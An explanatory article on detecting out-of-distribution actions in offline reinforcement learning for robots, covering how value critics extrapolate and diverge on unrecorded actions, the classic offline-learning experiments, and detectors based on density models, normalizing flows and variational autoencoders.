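# Out-of-distribution action detection and its role in safe robot learning from limited data

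## What is an out-of-distribution action?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) action, or unfamiliar action, is one that rarely or never appears in the training data for a given state. The term is used mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings without making new trials. The program has to compare recorded actions with unrecorded ones, and its predictions for the unrecorded ones are often wrong.

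### Learning to reach for a cup

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup on a table. Ten times a second, a computer reads the *state*, which consists of the joint angles, the joint velocities and the position of the cup. It then picks an *action*, which here is a single number, the speed of the gripper towards the cup. (A real arm with seven joints needs seven numbers.) The rule for picking the action is the *policy*, written π(a|s). For each state s, the policy assigns a probability to every action a, or a probability density if the action is a continuous quantity such as speed. After each action, the computer logs a *reward*, a number defined by the engineer, which here is 1 when the gripper closes on the cup and 0 otherwise.

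The policy should do well over the whole reach, so it should maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until the reward and γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. Suppose the cup is 0.6 m away and γ is 0.99. At 0.3 m/s the grasp comes after 20 steps and is worth about 0.82. At 1 m/s it would come after 6 steps and be worth about 0.94, if the cup has not been knocked over.

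A *critic*, or Q-function, is a learned estimate of the return that follows an action in a state, if the policy makes every later choice:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Many methods alternate between fitting a critic to the data and shifting the policy towards the actions that the critic rates highest (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024, *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*).

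To collect data, a few people steer the arm through several hundred reaches at speeds between 0 and 0.3 m/s. Every tenth of a second adds one row, (s, a, r, s′), to the *offline dataset*, containing the state, action, reward and next state. The *behaviour policy*, π_β, is whatever produced those rows, in this case a mixture of several people's habits. A policy trained on this dataset then proposes 1 m/s. Faster reaches received higher rewards within the recorded range, and the critic extrapolates that trend to 1 m/s, although the dataset has no examples of what happens to the cup at that speed.

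The most direct way to find out what happens at 1 m/s is to try it. Ordinary, online reinforcement learning explores this way many thousands of times, which Shimizu and colleagues call "expensive and dangerous". On a physical arm, each trial takes real time, someone has to put the cup back, and a bent gripper stops work for the day. A thousand reaches at ten seconds each, including resetting, take almost three hours and cover only one cup on one table. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of collecting data and the risk of exploring as the two practical reasons to learn from existing recordings.

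A robot's dataset can have many rows but little variety. A thousand two-second reaches make 20,000 rows, but nearly all of them lie along a few similar paths at cautious speeds. The more careful the operators are, the less their recordings show about what goes wrong near the limits of safe operation. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of robot arms for household chores, where engineers run targeted experiments to gather a large and varied dataset, but people's homes still differ from the laboratory.

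### Familiar in one place, unfamiliar in another

Suppose the operators often moved at 0.3 m/s through free space, but all slowed to under 0.05 m/s in the last few centimetres before the cup. Moving at 0.3 m/s beside the cup is then an OOD action, even though thousands of rows contain that speed. A histogram of all recorded speeds would not show this.

*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD actions as those that the behaviour policy does not choose in a specific state, even if they appear elsewhere in the dataset. It notes that some researchers therefore prefer the term "OOD state-action pairs". In its example, a behaviour policy choosing between three roads mostly takes the top one, occasionally the bottom one, and never the middle one. A simulator learned from those journeys has no representation of the middle road,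 and it also treats the bottom road as OOD, although the data contain it. Actions that the policy rarely takes can therefore count as OOD along with those it never takes, because a handful of examples may be too few to learn from.

An *OOD state* is a situation that the training data rarely or never contain, whatever action the robot takes in it. If no recording shows a toppled cup, a cup lying on its side is an OOD state even when the arm moves at an ordinary 0.1 m/s. When the cup stands in its usual place and the arm moves at 1 m/s, only the action is OOD. An OOD action can also lead to an OOD state. The first cause of OOD states that Zhou and colleagues list is an unreliable action that takes the robot into a situation missing from the recordings. But a robot can also start in an unfamiliar state, reach one by chance after ordinary actions, or face one because the world has changed since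 the recordings were made.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds, one for actions given the state and one for states. The state needs its own check because the data can show how often the operators chose a given speed in a state only if they visited similar states. If they never encountered a toppled cup, any estimate of π_β(a|s) beside one is an extrapolation, so a high estimate is no reason to trust the action.

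The OOD label indicates how much evidence supports the critic's value estimate for an action, not whether the action is good or bad. If one operator habitually clipped the cup's handle, that clumsy approach appears in the dataset hundreds of times and is therefore in-distribution. Mao and colleagues treat poor recorded actions as a standing problem, because when such actions dominate the dataset, methods that confine themselves to recorded actions have trouble escaping their influence. An OOD action can also work well, as moving at 0.35 m/s through free space may do even if no recording contains it. Wang and colleagues explicitly divide OOD actions into beneficial and detrimental ones.

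### Where to draw the line

Making "rarely" precise requires a quantity to measure and a threshold for it. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2022 that robotics had no generally agreed precise definition of OOD data. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also found that earlier studies had reached no consensus on what counts as OOD in reinforcement learning. For actions, most usage fits one of three definitions.

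**Low behaviour density.** Mao and colleagues define the *support* of the behaviour policy in state s as the set of actions with π_β(a|s) > ε, where ε is a small threshold. An action outside that set is OOD. If the operators' speeds in free space were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 m/s, the density would be 1/0.3, or about 3.3 per m/s, within that range and zero at 1 m/s, so the proposed speed of 1 m/s would be OOD for any ε.

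**Low density relative to the proposing policy.** This definition uses the ratio π_β(a|s)/π(a|s), the behaviour policy's density divided by that of the policy proposing the action. The ratio falls when the new policy favours an action that the operators seldom took. Theorists usually use the inverse ratio to assess how well a dataset covers a whole policy, so calling a single action OOD on this basis slightly extends their usage. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026), for instance, requires "overlap", meaning that the behaviour policy must have positive density wherever the new policy does.

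A related number is the concentrability coefficient. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

where d* is how often the best policy visits each state-action pair and d^b is how often the data contain it. The coefficient is never below 1, and it comes close to 1 when the recordings look like an expert's. Its size has a direct meaning for robots with little data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that a number of samples proportional to C* is enough to learn a near-optimal policy. If C* is infinite, because the best policy relies on something the data never contain, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy, however many rows it receives.

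The ratio can still be useful when the range of possible actions is vast. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the theorists' version can stay well bounded even with infinitely many actions, and gives the example of robot policies that draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. That version can become infinite if the behaviour policy has too little randomness. The ratio test also requires some spread in the policy that proposes actions. If that policy always outputs one exact speed, its density is an infinitely tall spike, so π_β/π is zero for every speed it proposes, familiar or not.

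**Distance from recorded actions.** Shimizu and colleagues call an action OOD if it lies at least δ away from the nearest action recorded in that state. With δ = 0.05 m/s and a fastest recorded speed of 0.3 m/s, the proposed 1 m/s is OOD because it is 0.7 m/s away, while 0.32 m/s is not. They measure distance because neural networks interpolate tolerably between examples but extrapolate poorly beyond them. Mao and colleagues also use distance from recorded actions, and they prove that, under a regularity condition, neighbourhoods drawn around enough of these actions approximate the support. Halving the neighbourhoods' radius multiplies the required number of samples by at least 2^d, where d is the number of action dimensions. The value of 2^d is 2 for a single speed and 128 for a seven-jointed arm.

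The three definitions can disagree. Suppose the proposing policy chooses speeds uniformly from a band 0.1 m/s wide, so its density there is 10 per m/s, while the behaviour density throughout the band is 0.05 per m/s. If both thresholds are 0.01, a speed in the band passes the density test, since 0.05 is above 0.01, but fails the ratio test, since 0.05/10 = 0.005. The policy always chooses speeds in this band, but the operators did so only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the time, so only that share of the data shows how the policy's actions would turn out.

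The density test also depends on the units of measurement. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second shrinks every density by a factor of 100, so 0.05 becomes 0.0005 and the same action now fails. The ratio is unchanged, because both densities shrink by the same factor. A density threshold quoted without units is therefore not very informative, and one carried over from another robot is even less so.

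Distance and density tests can also disagree. Suppose an operator once knocked the joystick and the arm shot forward at 0.98 m/s. A proposed action of 1 m/s is only 0.02 m/s from that recorded action, so a single accident lets a dangerous speed pass the distance test. If that was one row among 10,000 from similar states, the density over a band 0.1 m/s wide is about 0.001 per m/s, and the action fails the density test.

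Only the distance test changes as the dataset grows. Density and ratio describe policies, so they would be the same whether the operators had worked for an hour or a year. Yet 0.5% of 200 recordings is one row, and 0.5% of 200,000 is a thousand, which is a very different basis for a prediction. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish shifts in the distribution from the limits of a particular model's competence. A model can fail on rare inputs even when nothing has shifted, because its finite training set held too few of them.

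All three definitions are also idealized. In a continuous task, the arm never returns to exactly the same joint angles, so the dataset contains only one action per state, as *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024) observes. Applying a definition therefore requires using evidence from similar states, usually by fitting a model of the behaviour policy. A *detector* does this by scoring how unfamiliar an action is and comparing the score with a threshold, which introduces errors of its own.

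### Adding a limit on danger

So far the arm has had one aim, to grasp the cup soon. A knocked-over cup costs it nothing except the missed reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a *cost* c, which might be 1 whenever the arm upsets the cup and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le\kappa$$

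The objective is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit κ, which the user sets. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not rule out an accident on any particular reach. Leaving the discount aside, κ = 0.1 allows an average of one knocked-over cup in ten reaches.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the offline version as learning a safe policy from a given dataset under a cost constraint fixed in advance. Both expectations in the formula depend on what would happen if the new policy ran the arm. The policy doesn't run the arm during offline training, so both have to be estimated from the recordings, commonly with two critics, one for reward and a *cost critic* for danger. Neither critic has any data at 1 m/s, so the same proposed action can be estimated as both quick and harmless, and satisfy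 the constraint according to those estimates even if it would be dangerous on the real arm.

*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) therefore includes a further condition in the offline problem, D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, which limits how far the new policy may diverge from the behaviour policy. One common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_β) over the new policy's own actions, which uses the inverse of the earlier density ratio. When the average is also taken over states, a policy can meet the condition and still propose, in a few states, a speed that the operators hardly ever used.

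## Why do critics misjudge actions they have not seen?

A critic is a function fitted to data, so its estimates can be badly wrong for actions outside the range of that data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. These errors do harm because offline training selects the action with the highest estimate, which is often much too high, and then uses that estimate to adjust the critic's values for actions that are in the data.

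### A target built on a guess

No row of the cup dataset contains a return, and in most rows the reward is 0 because the grasp comes later. The usual way around this is to train Q(s,a) towards a *Bellman target*, which adds the recorded reward to the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Each update changes the critic to shrink the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the target y. Training towards targets that contain the critic's own estimates is called *bootstrapping*. If the grasp ends the reach, there is no next state, so the target is 1. Correct values should then spread backwards from those final rows, one step at a time.

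The row supplies s, a, r and s′, but the policy being trained chooses a′, which may be an action the operators never took. If it chooses an unrecorded speed of 1 m/s, the critic's estimate for that speed enters the training target for a recorded action at 0.3 m/s. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an overestimate for the unseen action makes the target too high, and the inflated critic can then reinforce the policy's choice of bad unseen actions.

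Many critics are ReLU networks, which build a curved function out of flat pieces. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), a key source of extrapolation error is that these networks tend to continue in a straight line beyond the data, so an upward trend at the edge keeps rising. In the cup task, a steady 0.2 m/s earns 0.74 and a steady 0.3 m/s earns 0.82. A straight line through those two points gives about 1.4 at 1 m/s, but no reach can earn more than 1, even if the cup stays upright. Between the two points, at 0.25 m/s, the same line gives 0.78, close to the true value of 0.79.

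Extrapolation can err downwards as easily as upwards, but the policy's search for the highest value favours the upward errors. Suppose ten unrecorded speeds are all truly worth 0.8, and the critic's errors on them are independent and bell-shaped, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will then be too high by 0.15 on average. With a hundred speeds to choose from, the figure is 0.25. The critic is unbiased on every single speed, yet the value that goes into the target is biased. (Where a controller minimises cost instead, the same selection favours underestimates, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes.)

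### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues give three causes of extrapolation error. The most obvious is absent data. If the dataset contains nothing similar to the pair (s′, a′), the estimate for that pair can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias can affect even actions that the dataset contains. When outcomes are partly random, a finite dataset gives the wrong probabilities for what happens next. Suppose a certain approach tips the cup over one time in ten, and the operators recorded it five times. There is a 59% chance that none of the five recordings shows a fall, in which case the critic learns from data where the approach never tips the cup. If outcomes were deterministic, one recording of each transition would remove this error.

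Training mismatch arises because the critic's training loss is an average over rows, so common actions dominate it. If 9,900 rows show slow movements and 100 show fast ones, a policy that always moves fast depends on estimates that received 1% of the training weight. Engineers can give the fast rows more weight, but this cannot help with 1 m/s, which appears in no row. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) likewise states that reweighting by density cannot reconstruct state-action pairs that are absent from the data.

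### How an error of 5 becomes an error of 495

A machine with a single state shows how bootstrapping affects such errors. The only recorded action earns a reward of 1 and returns the machine to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A second, unrecorded action earns nothing and also returns the machine to the same state.

Suppose that the critic always rates the unseen action 5 above the recorded one. The policy picks the unseen action for the next step, so the target for the recorded action is 1 + 0.99(Q + 5). Training settles where Q equals its target:

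$$Q = 1 + 0.99\,(Q+5)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = \frac{5.95}{0.01} = 595$$

The recorded action, whose reward is in the dataset, has a true value of 100, but the critic's estimate of it rises to 595. Each update adds 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 of new error and discounts the accumulated error by only 1%, so the total error grows until it reaches 495. A policy that follows this critic will always choose the unseen action, which has a predicted return of 600 and an actual return of 0.

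If the critic rates the unseen action 2 per cent higher instead of 5 points higher, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1.02 × Q, or 1 + 1.0098 × Q. Because the multiplier exceeds 1, the estimate keeps growing. Starting from the correct value of 100, it passes 430 after a hundred updates and 3 million after a thousand. With an excess of exactly 1 per cent, the estimate would settle at 10,000, which is 100 times the correct value.

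If the target also uses the recorded action for the next step, the equation is Q = 1 + 0.99Q, so Q = 100 whatever value the critic assigns to the unseen action.

The general form of this accumulation comes from Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. They call the problem *bootstrapping error*. Let ζ_k(s,a) be the distance between the critic's estimate after k rounds of training and the true value of acting optimally. Let δ_k(s,a) be the distance by which round k misses its own Bellman target, computed with the highest-valued next action. Then

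$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

The error in the current round is at most the new fitting error, δ, plus the discounted maximum error at the next state from the previous round. That maximum is taken over every possible next action, including actions missing from the dataset, for which training never directly reduces δ. If δ stays below d everywhere, applying the inequality repeatedly limits the total error to d/(1 − γ), or 100d when γ is 0.99. This bound allows large errors but does not prove that they will occur. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) derive a similar recursion in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and explain overestimation the same way, so the 2019 account is still in use.

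### Why the unseen value keeps rising

In the example, the gap of 5 points persisted however high the recorded action's value climbed. That would not happen if the critic were a table with one entry per action. An unseen action's entry would keep its starting value, say 105, and the recorded action's value would settle at 1 + 0.99 × 105 = 104.95. That is about 5 too high, whereas the value in the example climbed toward 595.

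A neural network shares parameters across actions, so raising its output for one action usually raises its output for similar actions too. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls the result *self-excitation*, in which an update that moves an estimate towards its target also raises the target.

They turned this into a test for divergence. The test uses a quantity k(x,x′), known as the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly an update at one input x moves the network's output at another input x′. Suppose there is a single row, x is its recorded state-action pair, and x* is the pair the policy chooses next. Their condition for divergence then reduces to

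$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x) > k(x,x)$$

The estimate diverges if raising the recorded value by 1 raises the next value by more than 1/γ, which is about 1.0101 when γ is 0.99. With the constant gap of 5 points, both values rise by 1 and training settles, but with the gap of 2 per cent, the unseen value rises by 1.02 and training diverges. A discount factor closer to 1, which robots need for long tasks, lowers this threshold and makes divergence more likely.

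For a whole dataset, the test becomes an eigenvalue calculation, and a positive largest eigenvalue predicts divergence. These predictions matched what Yue and colleagues saw across several discount factors. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the critic would collapse at step 605, and it did. The theory assumes that the policy's chosen actions have stopped changing, which they observed in their experiments but could not explain. They also left out the policy constraints and slowly updated target networks that practical algorithms use, so the test describes the mechanism better than it describes any particular modern system.

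### The same data, two outcomes

Fujimoto and colleagues gave the best-known practical demonstration of this in 2018. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network as the policy and another as the critic. They trained a DDPG learner on three different batches of data without letting it run any trials of its own.

The "final buffer" batch held everything recorded while another DDPG agent trained for a million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that it would try many things. For the "concurrent" batch, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. One of them controlled the robot, with milder noise, and both learned from its recordings. The "imitation" batch held a million steps from a fully trained agent that served as an expert.

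In all three cases, the learner, which could not try actions itself, did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and the learner's value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's data, it quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because its critic overestimated their value.

The concurrent result matters most because it rules out the easiest explanations. One agent learned to hop from exactly the data on which the other failed, using the same algorithm, and this gap appeared in every trial. The algorithm was therefore good enough, and so was the data, at least for the agent that collected it. By contrast, messy data might explain the final-buffer failure, and too little variety in the data might explain the imitation failure. The two concurrent agents started with different policies, and only one had its mistakes tested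 on the robot.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether a larger dataset would help. They trained SAC, another algorithm with separate policy and critic networks, on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's actual returns were negative while the critic's estimates were enormous positive numbers, and adding more expert data did not fix this. That makes sense if unfamiliar actions are the cause, because more expert recordings repeat the same good actions without showing what happens after a bad one.

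The unmodified algorithms often had much less trouble with data from a policy that acts at random. Such a policy gives every action the same chance, so no action is out of distribution. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly found that DDPG learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random movement. This is fairly encouraging for a robot with little data, since a small dataset can be enough if it covers the possible actions. But careful operators avoid random movement on a physical arm, and in harder tasks it generally fails to reach the situations that matter.

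The problem also occurs even when there are only a few possible actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested this on Atari video games, where the player presses one of a few buttons. They gathered 10 million steps from one partly trained policy, and many of the algorithms they trained on those steps played worse than that policy. Earlier in 2019, Agarwal and colleagues had reported success with standard algorithms on 50 million steps from an agent's entire training history. Their dataset was both larger and more varied, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and variety, but the HalfCheetah result suggests that variety mattered.

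As tests of algorithms, these experiments are history. DDPG and SAC have no built-in protection against unfamiliar actions in a fixed dataset, whereas *SMAC* reports that most offline methods now keep the policy close to the data, restrict the actions used in targets, or apply pessimism. (Early examples of such protection were BCQ and BEAR, which the Hopper and HalfCheetah papers introduced.)

### Why a single trial helps so much

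An online learner makes the same errors but can test them. If its critic overrates 1 m/s, the policy tries 1 m/s, the arm knocks over the cup, and a row with no reward enters the data. Training on that row lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the robot to try actions it has little data on.

In the one-state machine, a single trial of the second action is enough to correct the critic. The trial adds a row to the dataset with a reward of 0 and a return to the same state, which gives the critic a target for that action of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The estimates for the two actions then settle at 100 and 99, and the policy goes back to the first action.

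In offline training, the dataset never gains a row for the unseen action. The policy may propose that action in every round, but the robot never tries it, so no result is recorded. Training for longer only repeats the same updates with the row still missing.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of its own experience a learner needs. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games, with an active agent that played and a passive agent that learned from the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. They then let the passive agent play too and added its own experience to its training data. Much of the gap between the agents closed when this experience made up 10 to 20% of the data, and the gap disappeared when it made up half. On a physical robot,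 though, collecting this experience would mean trying whatever actions the critic currently overrates.

### Failure without inflated values

Bootstrapping, which Kumar and colleagues described as a key source of instability, explains only part of the failure. Ostrovski and colleagues tested its role by giving the passive agent the active agent's targets, which had been good enough for the active agent to learn from. The passive agent's overestimation disappeared, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

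In a stricter test without bootstrapping, researchers froze a trained agent and let it keep generating data. An exact copy then trained on that data, using the returns the frozen agent obtained as its targets. The copy already played well and only had to maintain its performance. Its estimates stayed accurate for the actions the frozen agent usually took but became badly wrong for unusual ones. Some of these errors were overestimates, and the copy's play collapsed. In a separate test, extra updates made passive learning worse, which rules out insufficient training as the explanation.

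An example in the appendix to Fujimoto and colleagues shows that a critic can value every recorded action correctly and still produce a useless policy. There are two states and two actions, A and B. Taking B in the first state earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0. The best policy alternates, taking B in the first state and then A in the second to return to the first. The dataset contains only those two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an older kind of critic, which averages over recorded examples of each action, correctly values B in the first state at 50.25 and A in the second at 49.75. But the dataset contains only one example of B, so the critic values B at 50.25 in the second state too. This puts B half a point above A there, and although no value has grown out of control, the policy keeps choosing B and earns nothing.

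Critics fail in two related ways. Bootstrapping can drive their estimates to 595 or infinity. Ordinary extrapolation alone can make a critic rank a bad unseen action above the good recorded ones, and the policy fails as soon as that happens. An engineer watching the training logs would notice the first failure but could easily miss the second. Ostrovski and colleagues saw strong and growing overestimation in only about 12 of the 57 games, yet across all 57 the active and passive agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average.

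*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) supports this distinction with a test on four simulated datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The critics learned only from recorded state-action pairs, so no unseen next action could inflate their targets. The researchers then found each critic's highest-rated action and measured its size as a fraction of the largest possible action.

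| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-rated action | Highest-rated action, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, Ultra maze | 81% | 98% | 98% |
| AntMaze, U-shaped maze | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| Pen, cloned data | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 62% | 95% | 94% |

The critics nearly always preferred an action close to the physical limit, well beyond the average recorded action. Straight-line extrapolation would produce this preference on all four datasets, and they differ enough that an action near the limit seems unlikely to be the best choice in every one. Still, an extreme action can be a good one, and the table does not compare the critics' values with true returns.

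Yue and colleagues had found that layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer in the network, effectively prevents divergence. It does limit how large the critic's values can become, but the last column shows that it hardly changed which action the critic rated highest in this test. A critic with stable, reasonable-looking values can therefore still send the policy to the edge of the action range.

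The problem can grow with the number of joints, because a value estimate that rises along a single action dimension may be enough to lead the policy to actions outside the data. If the recordings fill half of each joint's speed range, they cover half of the possible actions for one joint but at most 1/128 of them for an arm with seven joints. The critic then has to extrapolate over at least 99% of the arm's possible actions.

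## How can an unfamiliar action be detected?

A detector needs a score for how unfamiliar an action is. Training a classifier to produce this score would require examples of both familiar and unfamiliar actions, but the recordings contain only familiar ones. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* that unfamiliar actions are hard to define. An engineer can invent some, such as random speeds, but a classifier trained on those may recognise only that kind of unfamiliar action. The detectors below therefore learn from the recordings alone. Some model which actions the operators took, and others measure how loosely the recordings determine a neural network's output for an action.

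### Estimating the density

The most direct approach is to fit a model of the behaviour policy and use −log π_β(a|s) as the score. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the model. Suppose the model is a Gaussian and, in one state, the operators' speeds average 0.15 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. A speed of 0.2 m/s then has a density of 4.8 per m/s and a score of −1.6, while a speed of 1 m/s has a density of about 10⁻⁶² per m/s and a score of 142.

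A single Gaussian fails when operators perform the same task in two different ways. Suppose a box stands in front of the cup, and half the operators steer left around it while the other half steer right, all at a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s. The fitted Gaussian has a mean sideways speed of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. Its density is 1.2 per m/s at each recorded action and 2.0 per m/s for going straight ahead into the box. Going straight therefore scores as more familiar than either recorded action, even though no operator did it.

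A *normalizing flow* can represent both habits. It is an invertible network that turns a random number z, drawn from a simple Gaussian, into an action. Because each action comes from exactly one z, the density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(a|s)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around z. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its behaviour density with a continuous version, in which a learned velocity field gradually carries the noise to an action. Flow matching trains the velocity field without the complicated likelihood maximisation that older flows needed, and the density can still be computed afterwards.

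### When strange inputs look likely

Density models are known to fail on images because they can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind they were trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested a flow called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Encoding new CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.46 bits per dimension, while encoding photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, took 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

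*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to receive higher likelihoods, and that the failure appears with some datasets but not others. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed the more general explanation that the densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples.

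A standard Gaussian shows how this depends on dimension. Its density is highest at the centre, but a sample in d dimensions lies at a distance of about √d from it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, a typical sample is about 55 units from the centre, and its log density is 1,536 below the maximum. An input near the centre would have a very high likelihood but would almost never occur. In seven dimensions, the average gap in log density is only 3.5. The 2019 remedy compares an input's likelihood with the likelihoods of familiar data, so it can also flag an unusually high likelihood.

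The image results, which led many researchers to distrust density as a detector, may not carry over to robot actions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 datasets in which each example is a row of numbers. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen familiar example as more familiar than a randomly chosen odd one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The flow averaged 0.858, and the best of the 13 rival methods averaged 0.836. For comparison, they cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow when CIFAR-10 images were the familiar examples and house numbers were the odd ones. They attribute the difference to the tabular data's lower dimension and weaker correlations. Most of their datasets have fewer than 100 columns.

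Kim and colleagues define failure relative to rival methods, though. On one dataset the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but they did not count this as the kind of failure seen with images because only 7 of the 13 rivals did better, one of them by just 0.0002. They also chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies that a robot engineer usually lacks. Still, a seven-number command for an arm resembles a table row much more than a photograph, so density deserves more trust for actions than the image results suggest. This advantage is smaller for a policy that outputs fifty future commands at once, because its output has 350 dimensions.

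### Reconstructing the action

A *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an action and its state into a Gaussian distribution over a short code z, and the decoder rebuilds the action from the state and a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|s,a)}\big[\log p(a|s,z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z|s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big]$$

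The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rezaeifar and colleagues scored each action a by its squared reconstruction error, ‖a − â‖², where â is the rebuilt action. The networks were trained only on recorded actions, so they should rebuild others less accurately. The researchers tested this on recordings of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, using random actions, recorded actions with added noise, and recorded actions shuffled between states. The shuffled actions are a useful test because each one was recorded in a different state, so a detector has to take the state into account to detect them. Histograms showed mostly higher errors for all three kinds than for the original recordings, and the errors grew with the added noise.

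A good reconstruction does not prove that an action is familiar. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, warns that flexible networks with large codes can learn the identity map, which returns any input unchanged. The CVAE would then rebuild 1 m/s as 1 m/s, and the score would be zero. In the Walker2d test, the code had 12 numbers and the action had 6, so the code could hold a copy of the whole action, and only the penalty on codes discouraged copying.

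A code can also carry too little information. In the box example, if the code doesn't distinguish left from right, the decoder will output the average, which is straight ahead. Going straight ahead then has zero error, while each recorded detour has an error of 0.2 m/s. Wang and colleagues blame this kind of oversmoothing for the CVAE's weak results in their tests.

### Scoring the code

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a CVAE but ignored the rebuilt action. Their method, CPQ, scores the encoder's output by its divergence from the standard Gaussian, and flags the action when this reaches a threshold d. (CPQ then raises the predicted danger of flagged actions.) For a code with one number, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

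$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

An action whose code has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 gets a score of 0.03, while one with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 3.44. If the threshold were 1, the detector would accept the first action and flag the second. When a code has several independent numbers, the detector adds their scores.

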